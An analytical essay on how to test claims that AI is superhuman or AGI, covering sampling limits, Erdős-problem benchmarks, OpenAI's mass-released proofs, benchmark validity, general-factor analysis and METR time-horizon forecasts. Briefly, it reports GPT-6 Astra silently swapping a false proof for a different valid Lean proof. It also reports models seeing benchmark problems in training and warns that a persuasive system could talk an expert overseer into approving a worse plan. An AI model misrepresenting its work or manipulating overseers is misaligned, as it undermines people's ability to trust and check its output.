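"The best person" is also ambiguous, because different people are best at different things. A system in the top 5% at law, medicine, music and everything else would be a better all-rounder than anyone who has ever lived, but it would lose to thousands of specialists in each field.

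### Why percentiles run out

Burnell and colleagues would rank a system against a sample of adults. They warn that even a result at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability.

Beating everyone in a sample is much easier than beating every adult. Suppose a system beats 300 randomly chosen adults. If the testers drew one more adult, each of the 301 would be equally likely to be the best, so the new person would have a 1 in 301 chance of beating the other 300. We should therefore expect about 1 in 301 adults to be better than the best person in the sample. Out of 5 billion adults, that is about 17 million people, and a system that only just beat the sample's best member could lose to all of them.

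The system might also be far better than that and still have the same percentile. Testers can't easily fix this with a bigger sample. A system that 1% of adults (about 50 million people) can beat has about a 5% chance of beating 300 random adults, so a test of that size can't rule out 50 million superior people at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1,000 people could beat it, the system would have to beat about 15 million random adults in a row.

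Inviting the best people is much cheaper, as long as someone knows who they are. Chess has a rating list, but nobody can confidently name the world's best negotiator or head teacher.

A test is saturated once the system and the strongest people all get full marks, and it can then no longer be used to tell which is better. Whoever writes the answer key also has to know the answers, and a system loses marks when it is right and the key is wrong.

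### FrontierMath Erdős

Researchers can test an AI system on mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. If the system writes its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step.

The research institute Epoch AI built a benchmark from open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the standard list of these problems, chose 68 interesting and difficult ones from the 652 still open (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no internet access, and has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. A separate program then checks that the model has proved or disproved that exact statement and not an easier one.

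According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one of the original two in all six attempts and the other in all four, so those successes weren't luck. Astra had between two and five attempts at most of the problems it never solved.

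A success on this test is much more informative than a failure, because a model might find the idea for a proof and still run out of money before formalising it. A formal proof can be far longer than a written one. An OpenAI model had earlier settled an Erdős problem about distances between points in the plane with an 18-page written proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite.

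The 3% is also no longer a good guide to what AI can do with these problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs from OpenAI. OpenAI didn't produce those proofs in a run of the benchmark or within Epoch's limits.

Even a correct proof of an open problem doesn't by itself show superhuman ability, since human mathematicians regularly solve problems that nobody had solved before. A problem can also stay open because hardly anyone has tried it, which is why Epoch wanted Bloom's selection rather than a random one. It may even be listed as open only because the person who keeps the list hasn't seen the solution. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions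 in the literature. Better evidence of superhuman ability would be success on many hard problems in different fields, faster than any person or department could manage.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI claimed something closer to that on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The manuscripts came from a model that OpenAI hasn't released. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 63% of the 372 as claimed full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the claimed full solutions cover about 6% of them. Each result took, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

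Reviewers have found errors in the release, and OpenAI has so far withdrawn or revised 17 manuscripts, about 2% of the total. It withdrew three within a day because a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised the other 14 to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The true error rate is probably higher because mathematicians are still checking the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

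Sutherland worries most about results without a Lean proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that roughly 42% of the main results have one. Somebody has to read the arguments for the rest, and AI reviewers aren't yet a safe substitute. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted manuscript, not one of OpenAI's, that passed three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex before another checking tool, OSVerify, found an error that broke the proof. It also reports that OSVerify found a substantial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, that experts confirmed the mistakes, and that the main conclusions survived correction.

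A Lean proof removes most of this doubt, but a person must still check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Nobody had confirmed this for the formalised results when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from the release in which the manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but the formal version omits the requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation. Dropping a condition can strengthen a theorem if the condition was an assumption, or weaken it if the condition was part of the conclusion, so an expert has to check which applies.

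Such slips are common even in careful human work. Fifty of Epoch's 68 statements come from Formal Conjectures, a public collection. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) notes that the collection has had 511 corrections of this kind for its 3,604 statements, though some may concern the same statement. For the dataset itself, the results of 50 papers were formalised by hand and reviewed, and AI audits then found mistakes in 11. A person at least has much less to check than the whole proof. *LeanReviewBench* describes a large Lean project whose main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results, and a tool narrowed the ones a person should inspect to 14.

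People have also taken Lean proofs to show more than they do. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean version and found that the two don't match. One lemma in the written proof states a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They also gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra was supposed to translate this argument into Lean, but it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). So a successful check of the Lean code is no evidence that the accompanying paper is right.

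The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code matters less for a test of ability than for mathematicians who want to learn from the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the system still solved the problem.

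It's harder to evaluate a claim that outsiders can't inspect. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, but a committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until its members are convinced. On the same day, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow some computations must be, and published it with a Lean proof. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are examining that result and stress that their involvement doesn't certify it.

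The release is strong evidence that AI can produce new mathematics across many fields faster than any person could. It is weaker evidence of how reliably AI can do this, because OpenAI chose the problems and hasn't published the failures, which Sutherland wants to see released. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, in which case those questions would be "open" only because nobody had asked them before.

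### Contests with experts

Few fields have anything like Lean, but in some of them testers can compare a system with the best available people by counting results. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for persuasion in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations, which can be counted without judging the quality of the arguments.

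This is much better evidence than beating 300 random adults, since the opponents had trained for the task or did it for a living. But debate champions are only the best at debating, and persuasion has no world ranking. Persuading people of a claim also doesn't make it true. A contest covers only its own format, and it's hard to reproduce in an experiment how, for example, a union leader persuades people she has known for ten years.

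Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy. Competitors give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known, so the organisers don't need to know the answers in advance. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

The number of available questions limits how well a test can show that a system forecasts better than top humans. Suppose a system correctly gives each event a 70% chance and a top human forecaster says 60%. The system's average advantage is then (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 per question, but on a single question it gains 0.07 if the event happens and loses 0.13 if it doesn't. It would take about 340 independent questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. Organisers can collect that many questions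 about next month's elections and prices, but they would have to wait 30 years to score forecasts of events 30 years away.

Forecasting tournaments also show why the choice of opponent matters. The average of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters, so a system can outperform nearly every forecaster and still do worse than that averaged forecast.

### Consistency checks

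Sometimes we can tell that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. If it gives a 70% chance that a law will pass and a 50% chance that it won't, at least one of the figures is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr turned this into a method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse in some later years, which is impossible because a record changes only when somebody beats it. In another test, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

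Those systems are old now, but the method still applies to any system that answers related questions. It can't show that a system is superhuman, because a forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the check on opposites without knowing anything. A system can also fail the checks and still be superhuman. The chess engine could beat any human player despite its contradictions, and people contradict themselves too. The checks are most useful for finding particular errors in a system that people are about to rely on, but they don't show which of two conflicting answers is wrong.

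### Where no check exists

Much important work cannot be tested by formal proof, an agreed contest or an early outcome. Nobody can check promptly whether a constitution will serve a country well for a century, whether a research field is worth entering, or whether a company chose the right strategy when it could try only one. There is no neutral way to score moral judgement or philosophy, and literary quality depends on readers who disagree. Consistency checks apply to all of these, but they catch only contradictions, so a bad strategy would pass if it were coherent.

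Bostrom's definition covers "virtually all domains of interest", so these gaps are a serious problem for anyone who claims that a system meets it. Extrapolating from mathematics and games is an unreliable way to fill them, because developers can train a system most easily where a program can mark millions of answers. We should therefore expect the system to be strongest in the fields where we can test it, which makes superhuman proofs poor evidence of superhuman judgement about foreign policy.

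Experts can also rate the system's work, but their ratings become less reliable as systems improve. An expert can recognise a better plan than her own if she can follow the reasons for it, but a system that is more persuasive than debate champions might also convince her to approve a worse one. Oversight researchers are looking for ways to judge work that people can't check unaided. We can already test whether a system is superhuman at proving theorems, but until researchers find a method that works outside mathematics, tests will provide nowhere near enough evidence to show that a system is superhuman at virtually everything.

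## Whether the tests measure generality

GPT-6 Astra is useful for comparing the definitions. In September 2026, two prominent executives linked it to the arrival of AGI, and within days researchers had checked it against tests others had proposed since 1950.

### The claims about Astra

Jensen Huang posted that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra and mentioning the 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained it, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Huang, whose company sells these processors, also promised 400,000 more, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

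Greg Brockman was more guarded. He told reporters that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He also said he personally thought "we're there". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he singled out Astra's ability to operate a computer, often faster than a person. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he agreed with the interviewer that the meaning of AGI is unsettled. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

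Since neither man had named a test, the AGI Society assessed Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed. It concluded that no test is generally accepted. For Turing's imitation game, it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also listed OpenAI's results for Astra, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The list doesn't include human scores, so it doesn't show whether Astra did better or worse than a person would.

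The table below applies the main definitions to what is publicly known about Astra.

| Definition or test | Evidence | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Judges took the older GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time | Probably passes |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Matched people on one family of games | Shown only for those games |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten domains | No published score | Apparently never run |
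| Burnell and colleagues: profile of ten faculties | Some of the tests don't exist yet | Apparently never run |
| Morris and colleagues: at least Competent at most cognitive tasks | No agreed list of tasks | Undecided |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most valuable work | No test covers most paid work | Not shown |
| Coffee test and Nilsson's employment test | Both include physical tasks | Fails without a robot body |

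The only tests Astra clearly fails require a body. It succeeds most clearly at a conversation game and a set of video games.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone can check this prediction, but definitions of AGI differ on what such a failure would mean. If AGI requires human-level performance at everything, one failure could rule it out. Morris and colleagues, who require only "most" tasks, would ignore a few failures too odd to matter in practice.

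Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition or measurement to judge it by. That's a good reason to withhold a verdict, but it also counts against confidently saying that Astra isn't AGI.

The consultancy Forrester nominally agreed with Huang. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* defines the first stage of AGI as a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Such a system needn't be general or autonomous, so Forrester could be right by its own definition without supporting what most people would take Huang to mean.

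### The argument that AGI already exists

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had made a more careful argument seven months before Astra. Their comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that the language models of the time were already generally intelligent. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science.

One argument starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises it, a generally intelligent system doesn't have to meet some requirements that people tend to add, such as being perfect, mastering every field, working like a human brain or surpassing people. No person is perfect or knows every field, after all.

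Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent creative work. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. They argue that the models had reached the first two, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

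Chen and colleagues argue mainly from the premise that we should judge machines as we judge each other. We decide that a stranger is intelligent from what she says and does, without examining her brain. If she had won an olympiad medal, solved research problems in three sciences and written a decent short story, nobody would ask her to take another test. They think that asking a machine for more evidence than this shows a bias in favour of humans.

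They answer several standard objections with counterexamples. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. To the objection that models have no body, they reply that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They compare models, which typically wait for a request, to the Oracle of Delphi, which also waited. Another objection is that models need far more examples than a child does, and they reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year. The chess example contradicts Chollet, who would call the faster learner more intelligent.

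### The replies

In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. His example is a look-up table large enough to store a reply to every possible input. It could do any task that people can set through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, so the example isn't evidence of how a real model works, and Maudlin uses it only to make the logical point.

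He also argues that when someone answers well, we are right to count the fact that she is an unaided human as evidence. This objection is stronger because it affects what a test result means. Human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who passes a bar exam can almost certainly remember this morning's conversation and learn the way to a new office, so a short test lets us infer a lot about abilities it doesn't cover. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. Asking for more evidence about a machine is therefore reasonable, even if we hold it to the same standard as a person.

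Chen and colleagues could reply that people with severe amnesia can't store new memories either, and we don't deny that they are generally intelligent. David Duffy makes a similar comparison in the same discussion. This reply supports calling a model "generally intelligent" better than it supports saying that the model can do almost all human cognitive tasks, because a person with severe amnesia can't do most jobs without help.

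*Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Daniel Story finds a related shift in the comment, which defines general intelligence by what humans can do but then dismisses the demand for physical skills as a bias towards humans. An alien that could only talk by radio might well be intelligent, he says, but it couldn't do everything the definition covers.

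In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that human and machine behaviour call for different explanations. A language model works by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and he considers this a sufficient explanation of what it does. To establish AGI, he would want behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. This standard is too strict, because if biologists one day explained the brain completely, it would leave us no grounds for calling people intelligent. Knowing how a model was trained also isn't enough to know what it has learned. Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, says researchers still lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged.

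Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, that its advocates now treat good benchmark scores as enough, and that developers can train models for benchmarks. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The two groups often classified sources the same way, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

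Some of their other points are weaker. They reject definitions based on behaviour, but the formal definition they cite, by Legg and Hutter, depends entirely on the reward an agent's behaviour earns. Their claim that models struggle with long tasks has become harder to defend since METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. They also attributed AI's successes on open mathematical problems mainly to recombining known techniques before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts.

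If both sides accepted a complete record of how Astra would perform on every task anyone could set, they would no longer disagree about whether it copes with unfamiliar problems, how often it is confidently wrong or whether it can remember a month's work. Those are factual questions that better tests could answer. Maudlin would still say that how Astra produces its answers matters. Chen and colleagues would still say that it doesn't, and they would still disagree with Story about physical skills. Test scores can't settle these disagreements because they are about what "intelligence" or "AGI" should mean.

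### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people use it to measure. A written driving exam is a fairly valid test of whether someone knows the rules of the road, but a much less valid test of whether they can drive. Anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of AGI has to show that the score reflects the skill being tested and that the skill is a sign of general ability.

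Bean and colleagues reviewed several hundred language-model benchmarks in 2025 and found weaknesses in how the designers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Two of the best-known benchmarks have since turned out to contain many errors.

SWE-bench Verified measures how well a model fixes problems in real software by running tests on each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 82 of the audited problems (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so that percentage isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But even if every other problem were sound, those 82 would make up 16% of the benchmark.

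The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This tends to raise scores, while faulty tests lower them, and nobody can tell from a score how much each contributed. A gain of three points might come from better programming or from memorizing more of the answers. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, also needed extensive repairs. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version that corrected errors in 42% of all problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4, the hardest part, shrank from 50 problems to 43. The best model had solved about 5% of the original Tier 4 in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set (42 of 43 problems), then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

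The corrections can't account for most of this rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a model that solved every problem would still have scored 58%, so a model that scored 5% must have failed most of the problems whose answers were correct. Models have therefore improved at mathematics, even though the two percentages come from different versions of the test.

Developers' access to the questions is a separate concern. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported in early 2025 that OpenAI had funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to its data while developing o3, which answered more than a quarter of the questions. That access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o3 on the questions, but outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of how it had used the data.

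A benchmark can measure a skill perfectly without showing that a model has general intelligence. A full score on Tier 4 shows that a model can solve very hard mathematical problems with answers that a computer can check, but it isn't evidence that the model can run a meeting. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising scores don't show that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence if the benchmarks leave some of them out.

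Researchers can test the second step by checking whether one result predicts another. If ARC-AGI-3 measures a general ability to learn, models that do well on it should also do well on games its designers never saw and learn an unfamiliar office job faster. Claude Opus 5's much smaller gain on the Witness puzzle games is some reason to doubt that ARC-AGI-3 measures an ability that general. More detailed published results would also help. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, complains in Science News that many developers publish only one accuracy figure per benchmark, which doesn't show what kinds of question a model gets wrong.

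### Is there one general ability?

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, g, influenced all the scores. If AI models had a similar factor, a few benchmarks might be enough to measure their general ability.

Principal component analysis is the usual way to look for a general factor in test scores. Suppose we rescale models' mathematics and coding scores so that both have the same spread, then plot each model as a point, with mathematics on one axis and coding on the other. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at coding, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line is a single number that summarises both scores. The method works the same way with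 five tests, using one axis for each.

The result people usually quote is the share of the total spread that lies along the line. If there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With five tests and r = 0.71, the first principal component accounts for 77% of the variance in scores. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for 20%, since each test contributes a fifth of the total variance. Factor analysis, the method behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, is similar but also separates the variance the tests share from the variance specific to each one.

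In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the spread. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that in 2024 Ilić and Gignac found about 66% for 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call what they had measured "achievement" rather than "intelligence", because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to reason about new problems. Krakauer himself got 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

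In these figures, AI looks more general than people in large part because later models are better at everything than early ones. Similarly, shoe size goes with vocabulary among children aged four to fourteen because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Krakauer removed the effect of time by predicting each model's performance from its release date and comparing only the differences from that prediction. The first component still accounted for 77%, so time doesn't explain the whole pattern. But the models also learn from overlapping text, and their developers work to improve on the same well-known benchmarks. Either could make the scores rise together even if no single ability causes it.

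Krakauer also thinks that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. The second figure comes from only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a change.

His other evidence for specialisation is partly a product of the method. After he removed the first component, most pairs of the five benchmarks were negatively correlated, and the average correlation was −0.24. But that component was close to a plain average of the five scores, and once a model's average is subtracted, its scores above that average must be offset by scores below it. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, even if no model specialises in anything. The pattern among particular pairs may still mean something. For example,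 competition mathematics and hard science questions were positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and short programming tasks.

Even a perfect correlation between tests wouldn't show that any one model is general. Suppose three models score 10, 50 and 90 in both mathematics and law, and none of them can remember anything from one day to the next. The first component accounts for all the differences between their scores, but the analysis measures only how models differ, so it can't detect a weakness they all share. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing new memories.

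A system could also be general even if no single ability explains its scores. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that human expertise is mostly brittle and limited to particular domains, so an AI made of millions of specialised modules should count as general too. Even if that is wrong about people, such a collection might still qualify under OpenAI's charter. So testing for a general factor can't settle whether AGI exists.

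A single score can still be useful for comparing models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can place models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. In Epoch's table for models up to June 2026, GPT-5 scores 150.0, Claude Fable 5 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3. Epoch later gave Astra a score of 167.

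The index can't reliably separate models with close scores or show whether a model is AGI. The confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, so its 0.3-point lead over Fable 5 is too small to show which model is better. The table also lists the same score for GPT-5.5 at its low and highest reasoning settings, although such settings can change what a model achieves. The scale has no human score, so we can't tell whether 167 is above or below human level.

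### Agreeing on the definition first

People who choose a definition after seeing the results can usually find one that supports the verdict they want. An enthusiast can cite Astra's mathematics, while a sceptic can cite the coffee test. Aguilera Briones therefore proposes that institutions settle on a definition before they judge any claim of AGI. They would score candidate definitions on five criteria. They would also consider who wrote the definition, who gains from it and who may revise it, as well as who certifies the result and whether outsiders can verify it.

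Naming a test and a pass mark in advance would be a clear improvement on the September claims. If Huang had done this before Astra came out, readers could have checked his claim. It would also stop critics from rejecting a test only after a machine had passed it.

Chen and colleagues rightly object that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, but an arbitrary threshold can still be useful. Nobody becomes mature overnight on their eighteenth birthday, yet a voting law needs a minimum age. People can set a threshold for AGI without claiming to have discovered what intelligence is.

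A definition fixed in advance can still be a bad one. Turing described his imitation game in 1950, but when judges took GPT-4.5 for a human more often than they took the actual humans for human, few people concluded that this settled the question of machine intelligence. Aguilera Briones doesn't expect capability results alone to end the argument, because "intelligence" is a term of praise as well as a description. People other than the framework's designer also need to test it.

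After choosing a definition, someone still has to run the test. Hendrycks and colleagues had published their definition almost a year before Brockman announced the "AGI era", and OpenAI could have paid independent graders to apply it to Astra before the launch.

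## Turning a measured trend into an arrival date

People who agree on what AGI means can still disagree about when a system will meet the definition. Many forecasters start from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They decide what horizon AGI, or some milestone on the way to it, would require, and calculate when the trend will get there:

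arrival date = start date + doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of times the current horizon has to double. A two-hour horizon has to double three times to reach 16 hours, which takes a year if it doubles every four months.

The definition of AGI affects the calculation only by setting the required horizon. A forecaster who thinks an AGI should be able to do a month's work would enter 167 hours, one-twelfth of a 2,000-hour work year, while one who wants a year's work would enter 2,000. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so a one-month horizon was 3.8 doublings away and a one-year horizon was 7.4.

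| Doubling time | 167 hours (a work month) | 2,000 hours (a work year) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 122 days | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196.5 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

Raising the required task length from a month to a year delays the projected date by about ten months at the shortest doubling time and by almost two years at the longest. Each date is an estimate of when a model would complete half the tasks of that length, not of when AGI would arrive, and it assumes the tasks are like METR's, which are mostly technical.

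An employer would rarely accept a 50% chance of success on a month's work. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Getting from there to a month's work (167 hours) takes 7.2 doublings instead of 3.8, so at 122 days per doubling the date moves from May 2027 to June 2028. The 80% figure is uncertain, since other reasonable curves can double it, which would bring the date forward by four months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, in which case a stricter standard delays the date by a fixed amount.

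An error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the current horizon. If the true horizon for Opus 4.6 was six hours, the trend needs one more doubling, and every date in the table moves later by one doubling time. But the formula multiplies any error in the doubling time by the number of doublings.

### Which doubling time

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The 122 days in the table comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which gives four months as the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader. Using only recent models gives a rate closer to the current one, but with fewer models, one unusual result can change the rate more.

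METR calculated the 89- and 196.5-day doubling times before its curve-fitting correction of March 2026, which changed recent models' 50% horizons more than older ones. The largest cut was 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Over a two-year trend, a cut of that size would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by about four days. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

Changing the tasks had a much larger effect. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for old versions of GPT-4 went down and the estimate for GPT-5 went up, which made the trend steeper even though no model had changed. METR thinks the new suite is better but admits that it measures a slightly different quantity. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had times from successful human attempts for only five of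 them and estimated the times for the rest.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move an arrival date calculated with the formula by only about five months, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings at 122 days each. But the reanalysis kept METR's tasks, so it doesn't test the effect of choosing different ones. ErnestScribbler also couldn't check whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could affect the doubling time.

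### Whether the doubling time stays constant

METR fits an exponential curve because, for models up to March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. But METR also notes that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so the data support describing past growth as exponential but don't rule out a later slowdown.

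*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 essay on the Time Horizon 1.1 figures, predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that the fast growth since 2024 depends on developers spending a rising share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and that they can't keep multiplying that share once it is large.

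Small changes in the doubling time add up quickly. If every doubling after Opus 4.6 takes 122 days, the 2,000-hour horizon arrives in July 2028. If the first takes 122 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives in November 2027. If each takes 10% more time, it arrives in July 2029. In the shrinking case, even an infinite number of doublings would fit into 1,220 days, so the horizon would become infinite by June 2029. A forecaster who believes that doubling times will shrink steadily hardly needs to choose a required horizon, because the arrival dates for a year-long horizon and a century-long one are only months apart.

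Measuring progress by how long tasks take humans could also make it look steadier than it is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

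This could mean that early models doubled their horizons quickly because horizons in their range were easy to extend. It doesn't explain the later growth, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, already had a horizon of about an hour, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a little under a year later, a doubling about every 97 days. Opus 4.6 did unusually well on the few tasks that METR has made public. Without them, its horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes and the doubling time lengthens to about 122 days. So rapid growth continued well beyond the easy range, but two of the three doubling times in the table are consistent with this explanation.

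### The AI Futures method

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, start from milestones defined by what an AI company would do with its staff. An automated coder has arrived when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher has arrived when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group calls this AGI in its charts.

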